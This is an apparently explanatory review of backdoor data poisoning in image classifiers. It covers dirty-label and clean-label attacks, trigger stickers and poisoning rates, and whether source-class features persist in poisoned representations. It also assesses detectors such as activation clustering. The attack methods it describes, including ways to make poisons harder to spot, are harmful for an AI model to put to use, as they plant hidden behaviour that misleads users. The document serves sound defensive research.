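# Source-class features that remain in the representations of backdoor-poisoned inputs

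## Backdoor poisoning and the representations it produces

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden response that an attacker plants during training. The network classifies ordinary inputs correctly but assigns the attacker's chosen class to inputs that carry a particular pattern, called the trigger. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a traffic-sign classifier that recognises ordinary stop signs but classifies those with a small sticker as speed-limit signs. Later work often reuses this example.

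Attackers usually plant a backdoor through data poisoning, adding altered examples to the training set without changing the rest of the training process. The trained network's representations of these examples often lie apart from those of clean examples with the same label. Researchers disagree about why. The altered examples all carry the trigger, but many are also mislabeled, and either difference could cause the separation.

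### From image to class scores

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, a common size in these experiments, is 3,072 numbers, one for each pixel in each of three colour channels. The network passes them through a series of layers. In the basic design, each layer multiplies the previous layer's outputs by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result and applies a simple non-linear function: a_i = φ(W_i a_{i−1} + b_i). The outputs, a_i, are the layer's activations. Early layers tend to respond to edges and patches of colour, and later layers tend to respond to the more complex shapes that those edges and patches form.

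The penultimate-layer representation is the vector of activations that enters the final layer. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Demon in the Variant*, write it as R(x) for an input x, and the whole network as softmax(L(R(x))), where L is the final layer. L has a weight vector w_c and a bias b_c for each class c, and computes the class score w_c · R(x) + b_c. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 for "speed limit", "stop" and "warning" become probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%, so the network outputs "speed limit".

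During training, a loss function measures how far the network's output for each image is from the image's recorded label, whether or not that label is correct. The training algorithm adjusts the weights in all layers at once to reduce the total loss.

Two inputs can receive the same class scores and still have very different representations. In the handwritten-digit classifier that Gu and colleagues attacked, the last hidden layer has 512 activations, and the output layer computes ten scores as weighted sums of them. Ten sums cannot determine 512 numbers, so the representation can change along at least 502 independent directions without changing the scores. Inputs with the same label can therefore form two separate groups in the representation space.

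Even so, a second group is surprising, because training tends to pull inputs with the same label together. Papyan and colleagues (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained networks past the point where they classify every training example correctly, and observed that the last-layer activations of each class move towards the class mean. The within-class covariance, the average of (h − μ_c)(h − μ_c)ᵀ over all representations h and their class means μ_c, tends to zero. *MahaVar* (2026), a paper on detecting unfamiliar inputs, describes a related property of the final layer, which in the limit picks the class whose mean is nearest. At that limit, a stop sign labelled "speed limit" would have the same representation as every real speed-limit sign, with no trace of the poisoning. Training often ends well before then, so the two groups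 can remain apart, but this does not explain which features separate them.

### Two ways to poison a sign classifier

The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses one notation for poisoning with and without label changes. The attacker applies a trigger to some of the N training inputs and either keeps or changes the label of each. The poisoning rate is the share of the N inputs that the attacker alters.

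In dirty-label poisoning, the attacker changes an image's label as well as its content. For example, an attacker might paste a yellow square the size of a Post-it note near the bottom of a stop sign in a photograph and label the image "speed limit". The image's true class, stop sign, is the source class, and the class the attacker wants, speed limit, is the target class. Early in training, this image produces a large loss because everything in it except the sticker resembles the clean stop signs, which train the model to predict "stop sign". The sticker is the one consistent difference between the poisoned and clean stop signs, so weight changes that tie it to "speed limit" reduce the loss on the poisoned images without raising it much on the clean ones.

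Gu and colleagues carried out this attack on a data set of 8,612 images of US traffic signs. The backdoored network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network without the backdoor, so an ordinary accuracy check would not have exposed the backdoor. The researchers also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled the photograph "speed limit" with 95% confidence.

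The weakness of this method is that anyone who looks at the poisoned image can see a stop sign with the wrong label. Clean-label poisoning avoids this by adding the same sticker to a photograph of a speed-limit sign and leaving the label unchanged. The image may look odd, but its label is correct.

A correct label also makes the backdoor much harder to plant. The network can already classify the image from the sign itself, so the sticker does little to reduce the loss. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Tsipras, Turner and Mądry (2019) first added the trigger to correctly labelled images without changing them in any other way. Even at 25% poisoning, the attack worked more than half the time for only one target class. They then damaged the ordinary features by slightly altering each image before adding the trigger, either by blending it towards another class with a generative model or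 by adding a small perturbation that raised another classifier's loss. A person would still accept the label, but learning the trigger now did more to reduce the network's loss.

Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, left the images otherwise intact and poisoned more of them. Their traffic-sign experiment used 16 classes of German signs, with the 50 km/h speed limit as the target. They overlaid a faint wave of brightness, rather than a sticker, on 20% of the training images of that sign, with six cycles across the width of the picture. When they added a somewhat stronger wave to test images of other signs, the network classified several kinds of them as the 50 km/h sign with high probability. Other speed-limit signs were generally the easiest to convert, so the underlying picture evidently still affected the output, at least with a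 trigger this weak. They estimate that leaving the labels unchanged raises the share of images an attacker must corrupt by an order of magnitude.

### Training poisons and triggered test inputs

The attacker poisons the training set with some photographs and later wants the network to misclassify different ones. Here, a poisoned input is a training input that carries the trigger and is labeled as the target class. A triggered input is any input that carries the trigger, in training or at test time. The table shows how both attacks use the sticker.

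| Input | What the image shows | Recorded label | Source class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty-label, in training | Stop sign with sticker | Speed limit | Stop sign |
| Dirty-label, at test time | New stop sign with sticker | None | Stop sign |
| Clean-label, in training | Speed-limit sign with sticker | Speed limit | Speed limit, the same as the target |
| Clean-label, at test time | Stop sign with sticker | None | Stop sign |

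Under dirty-label poisoning, the training poisons and the attacked test inputs both come from outside the target class, so a finding about one group may well hold for the other, though perhaps not exactly, because training fitted the network to the poisons but not to the test inputs. Under clean-label poisoning, the training poisons are speed-limit signs that the network learns as speed-limit signs, so they have no separate source class. The test inputs do have one, because the attacker wants the network to mistake other signs for speed-limit signs. Tsipras and colleagues accordingly measure attack success as the fraction of test inputs from outside the target class that the network assigns to the target class once they carry the trigger. A claim that "the true class remains visible" in a clean-label attack can therefore only concern test inputs.

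Defenders work on both groups, but with different goals. *SCR* (Yang, Huang et al., 2026) searches a training set for poisoned images in order to remove them. *Kill it with FIRE* (Ahlers, Passon et al., 2026) tries to correct the output of a network already in use, since a car, for example, cannot simply discard a sign because it has a suspicious sticker.

Backdoors also differ in which test inputs they affect. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026), like much recent work, distinguishes source-agnostic triggers from source-specific ones. A source-agnostic trigger makes the model classify inputs of any class as the target class. A source-specific trigger works only on inputs from chosen source classes. For example, a sticker might make the model misclassify stop signs but not warning signs.

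### Two groups under one label

When some of the training images labelled "speed limit" are poisoned, the trained network's representations of the images with that label often form two groups, one clean and one poisoned. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) found such pairs of clusters in networks for digits, traffic signs and film reviews. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) showed that clean and poisoned images that overlap in their raw pixels separate in the learned representation.

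Poisoned and clean images overlap in raw pixels because the trigger changes an image much less than ordinary variation does. A 3-by-3-pixel trigger covers nine of the 1,024 positions in a 32-by-32 image, less than 1%, whereas a change of lighting, angle or background alters nearly all of them. This variation can also hide the differences between kinds of objects, which is why classification needs a network.

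Separability is how well an observer can tell poisoned and clean inputs with the same label apart by their representations. It is a property of the representations, and a detector can miss it, as an experiment in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (Tamang, 2026) shows. Tamang put a white 3-by-3 square on images from CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, and relabelled them as one target class. Tamang then ran two standard detectors on the activations of the network's last block of convolutional layers. One detector splits each label's activations into two clusters and flags the smaller. It caught 91.6% of the poisoned images when they made up 1% of the training set and 96.0% when they made up 5%. At 10% it caught none, although the backdoor worked on 97.2% of the test images.

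The two groups may have stayed separate despite the collapse at 10%. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so 5,000 relabelled images make up half of the images with the target label, and Tamang's detector does not flag a cluster that holds more than 35% of a label. At 5% poisoning the share is one third, just under the limit. The other detector scores each image by its squared distance from the label's mean along the direction of greatest variation. When the two groups are equal in size, the mean lies halfway between them, so both get similar scores however far apart they are. Tamang measured this detector's performance at 0.545, where 0.5 is chance, and two well-separated halves could produce about that result.

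Clustering can also suggest poisoning where there is none. An algorithm told to find two clusters will return two even for a label with no poisoned images, which is why Tamang's detector needs a size limit. The detector still flagged about 3% of the images in two of five training runs on unpoisoned CIFAR-10. Two clusters are evidence of poisoning only if they match the division between images the attacker altered and images the attacker didn't.

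The two groups do not always appear. *FLARE* (2024) plotted representations from shallow, middle and deep layers for several attacks. When the attack moved inputs of each class to a different label, rather than moving all inputs to one label, a patch trigger produced visible groups in shallow and middle layers that faded in deeper ones. With a trigger that slightly warps the whole image, most layers showed no clear groups. These two-dimensional plots can lose a separation that exists in the full space, but they are enough reason to say that the groups appear often rather than always.

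How well poisoned images separate from clean ones also depends on what variation is removed first. Yang and colleagues note that some poisoned images blend into the variation within their labelled class, so their method removes part of it. For each image, they find the weighted average of clean representations from that class that is closest to the image's representation, subtract it, and look for remainders that share a direction. Across up to twelve attacks on each of three data sets, this caught on average more than 99.5% of the poisoned images, with false alarms below 2%. The test covered only backdoors that worked at least 80% of the time, so the method may perform worse when a model has barely learned the trigger.

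A detector works the same way whatever the leftover consists of. In the dirty-label example, the leftover is whatever the representations of poisoned stop signs do not share with those of clean speed-limit signs. Poisoned stop signs differ from clean speed-limit signs in both the trigger, a yellow square, and the features of their true class, such as the red octagon. Either or both could make them a distinct group.

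Chen and colleagues argue that the network responds to features of the source class as well as to the trigger, and that this combination sets the poisoned inputs apart. Tran and colleagues emphasize the trigger, whose signal is amplified during training because the trigger alone strongly indicates the label. Tang and colleagues give a reason to think that the balance between source-class features and the trigger depends on the labels in the training data, in particular on whether the data include images that carry the trigger but keep their correct labels.

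## How the gap divides into a source-class part and a trigger part

The three explanations disagree about the make-up of one vector: the difference between the average representation of the poisoned images and that of the clean images with the same label. In the dirty-label example, let m_P be the mean penultimate-layer representation of the poisoned stop signs, m_T that of clean speed-limit signs, and m_S that of the same stop signs before the attacker added the sticker. The mean trigger displacement, d = m_P − m_S, is the average change that the sticker makes. Adding and subtracting m_S gives

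m_P − m_T = (m_S − m_T) + d.

The left side is the gap. On the right, m_S − m_T is the difference between clean stop signs and clean speed-limit signs, and d is the effect of the sticker. The equation is only arithmetic, so it holds for any network and any trigger. Experiments can measure how large the two terms are and which way they point.

Several groups have measured d. Ahlers and colleagues average it over 100 pairs of images with and without the trigger. Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) compute the same average for networks that process an image as a set of patches, in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*. The closest published form of the whole identity is in *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* by Li, Xiang and colleagues (2023). In their simplified two-class model, clean inputs have mean μ in the target class and −μ in the source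 class, and triggered inputs have mean −μ + ε. Subtracting the target mean from the triggered mean gives −2μ + ε, where −2μ is the difference between the class means and ε is the shift caused by the trigger.

Li and colleagues compare triggered images with clean images of the source class, which isolates the shift. Tran and colleagues compare them with clean images of the target class, which gives the whole gap. The separations they report are therefore different quantities. Li and colleagues also found that the trigger barely changed the activations of a late neuron in a network trained on clean data, so a large d comes from what the network learned, not simply from the altered pixels.

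In clean-label poisoning, the poisoned images are themselves speed-limit signs. If the attacker picks them at random, m_S = m_T, and if the attacker then adds only the trigger, the gap reduces to the trigger term d. Attackers often alter the images in other ways too, which adds a term that can include features of another class. In the attack in *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (2024), small perturbations shift target-class images towards the class that the attacker later wants the network to misclassify. To test whether the perturbations carry features of that class, the researchers removed all real images of it from the training data, gave its label to the perturbed images, and checked whether the resulting model could recognise real ones. They concluded that the perturbations do carry those features.

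### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. The representation has three coordinates, which respond mainly to stop-sign features, speed-limit features and the sticker. The "stop sign" score is the first coordinate, and the "speed limit" score is the second plus half the third. Adding the sticker shifts the representation by d = (−4, 3, 9).

| Images | Mean representation | "Stop sign" score | "Speed limit" score |
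|---|---|---|---|
| Clean stop signs | m_S = (10, 0, 0) | 10 | 0 |
| Clean speed-limit signs | m_T = (0, 10, 0) | 0 | 10 |
| Poisoned stop signs | m_P = (6, 3, 9) | 6 | 7.5 |

The network labels the poisoned stop sign "speed limit", with a score of 7.5 against 6 for "stop sign", although the input's stop-sign coordinate is twice its speed-limit coordinate. The label alone would not show how much of the stop sign remains in the representation.

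The gap is (6, −7, 9), with a squared length of 36 + 49 + 81 = 166. The class difference, (10, −10, 0), has a squared length of 200, and d has a squared length of 106. These add up to 306 rather than 166 because the squared length of a sum also includes twice the dot product of the two vectors, which here is 2 × (−40 − 30) = −140. Including it gives 200 + 106 − 140 = 166.

The cross term is negative because the sticker lowers the stop-sign coordinate and raises the speed-limit coordinate, which undoes part of the class difference. Some opposition of this kind is likely in any successful attack, since the trigger has to overcome a clean stop sign's ten-point lead for "stop sign". *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) describes this as pushing the image from its true class to the target class.

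The push need not weaken the source features. With d = (0, 0, 21), the target's score would exceed the source's, 10.5 to 10, because of the sticker coordinate alone, and the cross term would be zero. But if the trigger moves the stop signs any closer to the clean speed-limit mean, the cross term must be negative, because otherwise the gap would be at least as long as the class difference.

### Why the parts have no fixed percentages

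The class difference accounts for 120% of the squared gap of 166, the trigger displacement for 64% and the cross term for −84%. Splitting the cross term equally between the two parts gives 78% to the class difference and 22% to the trigger. Dividing the gap in proportion to their unsquared lengths, 14.1 and 10.3, gives 58% and 42%. None of these is the correct answer, because the identity does not determine how to divide the cross term between the two parts.

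The split also depends on how distance is measured. How easily a detector can separate two groups depends on the gap relative to the variation within them. Tran and colleagues prove that their method works if the squared distance between the two means is at least 6σ²/ε, where ε is the poisoned fraction of the label and σ² is an upper limit on each group's variance in any direction. Suppose the clean speed-limit signs have a standard deviation of 3 along each of the first two coordinates and 1 along the third. Measured in standard deviations, the squared gap is 36/9 + 49/9 + 81, or about 90. The sticker coordinate accounts for 90% of this, compared with 49% of the unscaled squared gap.

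More basically, the class difference does not measure the source-class residue, because it compares only clean images. If the sticker erased the stop-sign coordinate completely, with d = (−10, 3, 9), the poisoned images would sit at (0, 3, 9) and have no stop-sign features left. The class difference would still have a squared length of 200, and the erasure would appear in d.

This matters for a second account that Qi and colleagues discuss, in which the network learns a separate shortcut that depends only on the trigger. If the shortcut sends all triggered images to the same place, d must differ between source classes, because it has to cancel the features of stop signs in one case and of warning signs in another. A displacement that is identical for all classes would preserve the differences between them in full.

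### What the training loss leaves free

Training on the label "speed limit" doesn't necessarily remove the stop sign from the representation. The loss depends on the representation only through the class scores, and changes along some directions don't affect those scores, as in the digit classifier with 512 activations and ten scores. These directions make up the layer's null space. *Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks* (Cook, Zare and Gader, 2020) uses them to detect unfamiliar inputs.

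In the example, the null space is the line through (0, 1, −2). Moving the poisoned image along it can give (6, 5, 5) or (6, 1, 13). Both points still have scores of 6 and 7.5, but the squared gap is 86 for the first and 286 for the second, so the same loss can occur with gaps of very different sizes.

The softmax depends only on the differences between scores. The representation can therefore move in one more direction, which shifts all scores equally, without changing the output probabilities. An image at (10, 3, 17) scores 10 for "stop sign" and 11.5 for "speed limit". With only these two classes, the network gives "speed limit" a probability of 82%, the same as for scores of 6 and 7.5, even though the stop-sign coordinate is as high as in a clean stop sign.

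The trigger only has to move an image across the decision boundary, where the two scores are equal, rather than all the way to the target mean. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) points out that the smallest displacement that changes the class is proportional to the margin to that boundary. In the example, that displacement is 6.7 long, less than half the distance between the two clean means, and leaves the stop-sign coordinate at 5.6.

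An image that has only just crossed into the target class should be easy to return to its original class. In the example, undoing 13% of d is enough to restore "stop sign". Karayalçin and colleagues found something similar when they made small adversarial changes to triggered images, chosen to change the network's current prediction. Roughly 20% to 50% of the images returned to their original class, and the changes moved the late activations against d. However, the altered image passes through the whole network again, so the true class may have come from the early layers rather than from anything left in the late ones.

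The loss favors shrinking part of the residue, though it does not require the residue to vanish. Lowering the "stop sign" score widens the target's lead, which still reduces the loss after the image has crossed the decision boundary. Neural collapse, the tendency of representations with the same label to gather around their mean, adds to this pressure. Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, argues that neural collapse turns dirty-label poisons into near copies of clean target images.

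The size of this effect varies between data sets. Gu, Javidi and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse*, measured the spread within labels relative to the spread between them. On German traffic signs, this ratio rose from 0.16 in a clean network to 5.06 in one trained with 20% poisoning. On CIFAR-10, the difference was not significant. The traffic-sign result shows that poisoned networks can stop well short of neural collapse, but because the ratio averages over all labels, it does not show whether the poisoned images themselves caused the increase.

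Even a network that has nearly collapsed can preserve the true class. *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (Yang, Steinhardt and Hu, 2023) merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs, such as aeroplanes with dogs, and trained a network on the five merged labels. The representations formed five groups, each containing two smaller clusters that matched the original classes. These smaller clusters remained after 1,000 passes through the training data. A clustering algorithm split each group in two without using the original labels, and a linear classifier trained on the resulting clusters identified the original classes of test images with over 93% accuracy, about as well as an ordinary network trained on all ten labels.

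This is strong evidence that a shared label does not by itself erase the differences between the classes it covers. Backdoor training is a harsher test because a high "stop sign" score raises the loss on the poisoned images, whereas training on the merged data did not penalise the network for keeping dogs and aeroplanes apart. The penalty applies to residue that contributes to the "stop sign" score, but not to residue in the null space.

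### Four groups of images in one network

Measuring the residue directly requires images of speed-limit signs with the sticker, which the identity leaves out. Let m_Q be their mean representation. An experimenter would compare clean and triggered images of both stop signs and speed-limit signs in one fixed network, because the coordinates of separately trained networks do not correspond. The triggered images should be copies of the clean ones with the sticker added, so that lighting and background cancel out. Test images are preferable because the network may have memorised the poisoned images it was trained on.

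Triggered stop signs and triggered speed-limit signs carry the same sticker, and in a successful attack the network gives them the same label. They differ only in their true class, so m_P − m_Q measures the source-class residue. The sticker's effect on images that already belong to the target class is m_Q − m_T. Together they make up the gap:

m_P − m_T = (m_P − m_Q) + (m_Q − m_T).

Suppose m_Q is (0, 11, 9) in the example. The residue is then (6, −8, 0), which has length 10, or 71% of the original distance between the classes. The sticker's effect is (0, 1, 9), which has length 9.1. The cross term is now only −16, because the erased part of the stop sign no longer counts twice, once as class difference and once, with the opposite sign, as displacement.

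The three views predict different results:

| View | Residue, m_P − m_Q | Trigger effect on target images, m_Q − m_T |
|---|---|---|
| The true class stays visible | Large, a substantial part of m_S − m_T | Present, since the network also detects the trigger |
| The trigger dominates | Small compared with the trigger effect | Large |
| The training labels decide | Small if all triggered training images have the target label, larger if some keep their correct labels | Large in the former case, smaller in the latter |

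The top row follows from Chen and colleagues' claim that the network identifies source-class features together with the trigger. The middle row is a stronger claim than Tran and colleagues make, because a network could amplify the trigger and still keep the source features. Testing Tang and colleagues' view requires repeating the four-way comparison in two networks, one trained with correctly labelled triggered images and one trained without them.

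Granziol reports much of this comparison for a CIFAR-10 network with 1% poisoning and aeroplanes as the target. The means of the nine other classes lie 5.1 to 6.2 from the clean aeroplane mean, and adding the trigger reduces these distances to between 1.1 and 1.8. The cross term is therefore negative for every class, and the trigger cancels most of the class difference. Triggered aeroplanes lie 1.9 from the clean aeroplane mean, slightly farther than the triggered images of any other class. In this network, the trigger can therefore produce a gap of the full observed size even when the image's true class is the target class.

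That result favours the trigger, but it doesn't determine the size of the residue, because Granziol gives no distances between the triggered groups. Triggered trucks are 1.8 from the clean aeroplane mean and triggered aeroplanes are 1.9 from it, so the two groups could be between 0.1 and 3.7 apart, depending on their directions from that mean. Clean trucks and clean aeroplanes are 5.6 apart, so the residue for trucks could be between 2% and 66% of the original class distance.

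## The view that poisoned inputs stay close to their true class

Granziol's distances are compatible with almost any amount of source-class features remaining in the representation. Chen and colleagues expected many to remain. In their account, the network classifies a clean speed-limit sign from the features of speed-limit signs, but classifies a poisoned stop sign from the features of a stop sign together with the sticker. The last hidden layer should therefore respond to the poisoned sign much as it responds to other stop signs.

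Their argument assumes that a poisoned image largely resembles other images of its source class, and that a successful backdoor should leave the network able to tell clean source images from clean target images. If a poisoned stop sign produces activations like those of clean stop signs, and clean stop signs produce activations unlike those of speed-limit signs, then the poisoned sign's activations must also differ from those of speed-limit signs. Variation within a class should matter less, because training never required the network to tell one speed-limit sign from another.

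The way image networks compute makes this plausible. Suppose an attacker pastes a 3-by-3-pixel patch onto a 32-by-32 image, and the first layer applies filters that each cover 3 by 3 pixels. Each filter's output changes at no more than 25 of 1,024 positions. The patch affects a larger area in later layers, but the weights that respond to a red octagon must remain for clean stop signs, and a poisoned stop sign gives them nearly the same input. For the octagon response to disappear, the network would also have to learn to suppress it whenever the patch is present, which the training loss somewhat encourages.

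The second premise concerns only clean images, so it keeps m_S and m_T apart but puts no limit on m_P. A network could separate clean stop signs from clean speed-limit signs perfectly and still map every image with a sticker to a third region, where no octagon features remain. The argument therefore makes residue likely but does not guarantee it.

### Activation clustering

Chen and colleagues used this reasoning to build a detector that needs no trusted data. The defender trains a network on the suspect data, runs every training input through it, and records the last hidden layer's activations as one vector per input. The defender then groups the vectors by label and, within each group, reduces each vector to 10 numbers, because distances become less informative in very many dimensions. This reduction uses independent component analysis, which looks for directions along which the data vary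 as independently of each other as possible. Reducing the vectors to 6 or 14 numbers worked about as well.

The k-means algorithm then divides each label's vectors into two clusters. It starts with two centres, assigns every vector to the nearer one, moves each centre to the mean of its vectors, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. The defender still has to decide whether either cluster is poisoned, because the algorithm returns two clusters whether or not the data is poisoned.

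On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Chen and colleagues inverted a few pixels in the bottom right corner of some images and raised their labels by one, so that a 3 became a "4" and a 9 became a "0". With 10% of each label poisoned, the clusters separated clean from poisoned images with 99.97% accuracy. The results at 15% and 33% were nearly identical.

Clustering the raw pixels at 10% poisoning gave an accuracy of 58.6%. This overstates how well the method worked, because calling every image clean would have scored 90%. A better measure is the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged images that are poisoned) and recall (the share of poisoned images that are flagged). Clustering the raw pixels gave an F1 score of 15.8%, slightly below the score of about 17% expected from splitting the images in half at random. Clustering the activations gave 99.96%.

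At 33% poisoning, however, clustering the raw pixels gave 90.8% accuracy and an F1 score of 86.4%. The trigger covers so few pixels that most of this separation presumably came from the shapes of the digits. In images this simple, differences between true classes can apparently produce two clusters with little contribution from the trigger or from training.

The detector did equally well in the other two tests. The first used traffic signs in five broad classes, and the poisoned images were stop signs with a sticker added, labelled as speed limits. The detector made no errors at 15% or 33% poisoning. At 10% or less, the researchers could not implant the backdoor. In the second test, they added the signature "travelerthehorse" to positive film reviews and labelled them negative. The detector again made no errors with 10% of the negative class poisoned.

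These scores show that the gap exists, but a strong response to the trigger alone would produce them too. The design of the digit attack also favours the source-class view. The same corner pattern turns a 3 into a "4" and a 4 into a "5", so the network must identify the digit to give the attacker's label. It would not need to do so if the attack sent every class to one label.

### Poisoned 4s, 5s and 6s

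More direct evidence comes from an experiment in which Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with 4s, 5s and 6s. They tested whether two clusters would still separate poisoned images from clean ones when a label contained several kinds of each. The clusters did so with 99.9% accuracy. In a similar test, clustering perfectly separated poisoned stop signs and speed-limit signs from the clean images in a warning class that included pedestrian crossings, road dips and traffic lights.

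The researchers then plotted the activations of the 7+ class alongside those of clean 4s, 5s and 6s. The poisoned digits lay together, close to the clean digits of their source classes, while the 7s, 8s and 9s were much less clearly separated from one another. Both observations fit the hypothesis, and they are the paper's most direct evidence of where the poisoned inputs lie relative to their true class.

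The plot shows only the first three principal components, the directions along which the data vary most. When poisoned images are a small share of the data, a direction along which only they move contributes little to the total variation and may be left out. In the invented example with stop signs, the poisoned stop signs are only somewhat closer to the clean stop signs than to the clean speed-limit signs when all three coordinates are included, at distances of 10.3 and 12.9. Without the sticker coordinate, the distances are 5 and 9.2, and the poisoned signs seem to belong with the stop signs. Chen and colleagues give no distances in the full space, so it is unclear whether something similar happened to their digits.

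The network was also small, with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. A deeper network has more layers in which the trigger could suppress source-class features.

Their explanation for the overlap among 7s, 8s and 9s, that the network never had to learn the differences, does not hold generally. When Yang, Steinhardt and Hu merged pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, the original classes still formed separate clusters under the shared label. Two-means clustering could therefore split a merged label by its original classes instead of by poisoning. It did not do so here, which suggests that the poisoned digits were farther from the merged class than its three digits were from one another.

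Even if the poisoned digits do lie near clean 4s, 5s and 6s in the full space, the source features may not cause the gap. The four-way comparison needs 7s, 8s and 9s with the trigger, but the plot has none. If those images also lay outside the clean cluster, the trigger could produce a gap without another digit's features, as it did for Granziol's aeroplanes.

### Retraining without the suspect cluster

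Chen and colleagues recommend deciding whether a cluster is poisoned by a method they call exclusionary reclassification. The defender removes the cluster from the training data, trains a new network on the rest, and uses it to classify the removed inputs. Let l be the number of inputs the new network assigns to their recorded label, and p the number it assigns to the most common other class. If l/p is below 1, the defender treats the cluster as poisoned and takes that other class to be its source.

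The table gives the results and the silhouette scores for the same labels. A silhouette score compares each point's distance from its own cluster with its distance from the other one. It runs from −1 to 1, and values near zero mean the clusters overlap or nearly touch.

| Poisoned label | True class of the poison | Share of suspect cluster assigned to the true class | Silhouette, poisoned | Silhouette, clean |
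|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 0 to 5 | The preceding digit (9 for 0) | 90–98% | 0.10–0.33 | 0.08–0.11 |
| 7+ | 4, 5 and 6 | 90% | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Speed limit | Stop sign | 45% | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Warning sign | Stop sign and speed limit | 99% | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Negative review | Positive review | 95% | 0.30 | 0.07 |

The method identified the poisoned cluster every time. Even the speed-limit result counts as a success, because the new network labelled almost none of those images "speed limit", though it correctly classified fewer than half of them as stop signs.

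The 90–98% figures show that the removed images still contain recognisable source content, as a person looking at them could confirm. They don't measure how much of the source class is left in the poisoned network, which was used only to pick out the cluster. The network that classified the removed digits had never learned to connect the corner pattern with the wrong label, so it classified a 3 with a few inverted pixels as a 3. It would have done the same if the poisoned network's last hidden layer had erased every trace of the digit. The suspect reviews also still contain source content. Besides the signature, their characteristic words included "good" and "fun", which are unexpected in a cluster of negative reviews.

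The silhouette scores for the poisoned network are modest. For warning signs, the score was the same with and without poison, even though clustering separated the poisoned signs without error. The groups can evidently be distinct without being far apart relative to their spread.

Chen and colleagues also tried to repair a digit network trained with 33% poisoning by giving the poisoned images their true labels and continuing training on those images. This training converged after 14 passes, whereas a new network needed 80 passes through the full data set. Error rates on a mixture of clean and triggered test images fell from 31–35% to below 2% for every digit. Fast repair would be expected if the network still represented the digit beneath the trigger, but there is another possible explanation. The network already had the features it needed to recognise clean digits, and further training could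 have reconnected them to triggered images at any layer.

### Typical and untypical images

He, Xing and colleagues (2023) report in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling* (published in Transactions on Machine Learning Research in 2024) that where a poisoned image ends up in a network's representations seems to depend on how typical the original image was of its class, not on the trigger alone. They measured two distances for each poisoned CIFAR-10 image. The first was from the original image to the mean of its true class, in the penultimate layer of a network trained on clean data. The second was from the triggered image to the mean of the target class, in the same layer of the backdoored network.

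Images more typical of their true class tended to end up farther from the target class, both with a small patch as the trigger and with a trigger blended faintly over the whole picture. This is expected if source-class features remain after poisoning, since a typical cat image has more cat features for the trigger to overcome.

He and colleagues show the relation in scatter plots but give no correlation coefficient, so its strength is uncertain. Distance from a class mean also doesn't indicate the direction in which an input differs from that mean. An atypical cat image may look like a dog, or it may be blurred and produce weak activations overall, which places it closer to every class mean.

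Their attack provides a more controlled test. They poisoned images to which a clean network gave nearly equal probabilities of belonging to the true class and the target class, rather than choosing images at random. On ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, activation clustering reduced the success of a randomly placed patch attack from 99.9% to 0.6%. When the attack used the borderline images, the defence reduced its success from 93.6% to 20.5%. The patch and the number of poisoned images were the same, so the difference came from the choice of source images. However, success after a defence only indirectly measures how close poisoned inputs stay to their true class, and about four-fifths of the triggered images still failed to fool the network.

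He and colleagues also derive the effect in a simple model, in which each class fills a disc of radius r and the target class is centred at the origin. The trigger adds a fixed vector a to a source image x. As the number of samples grows, the squared distance between the poisoned image and the target class, scaled by the variance of that class, approaches 4‖x + a‖²/r². This distance is smallest when the source image is on the near edge of its disc. The model assumes that the trigger shifts all images by the same vector, which fully preserves their relative positions, so it can explain how retained source-class features would produce the effect but cannot be evidence that a trained network retains them.

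### Larger networks

The closest thing to a replication on a larger network comes from a detector that checks images as the network receives them. In *Test-Time Detection of Backdoor Triggers for Poisoned Deep Neural Networks*, Li, Xiang and colleagues (2021) poisoned CIFAR-10 with 100 images from each of nine classes and trained ResNet-18 on the poisoned data. They estimated the trigger from the trained network, added the estimate to clean images of each source class, and fitted a statistical model to each group's penultimate-layer representations. When the network assigned a new image to the target class, they checked which group it matched best.

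This method identified the true class of 69% of images with a faint chessboard pattern, 63% of those with a single altered pixel, and 89% of those with a white square. Guessing among nine classes would give 11%. The method worked best on the penultimate layer. The figures were 49%, 37% and 64% four convolutional layers earlier, although averaging the activations there to reduce their number may have discarded some information.

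So the source class can still be identified at the end of a much larger network than Chen and colleagues used, even when all triggered images go to one label. But this doesn't show that triggered images stay close to their source class, because Li and colleagues compared them with other triggered images, not with clean images of that class. They also rescaled the features to the same variance, so a small but consistent difference between triggered cats and triggered dogs could be enough to tell them apart. In *Information Blackhole*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) likewise describe poisoned inputs as forming subclusters by source class in networks that reconstruct three-dimensional shapes, but they expect classifiers to behave differently.

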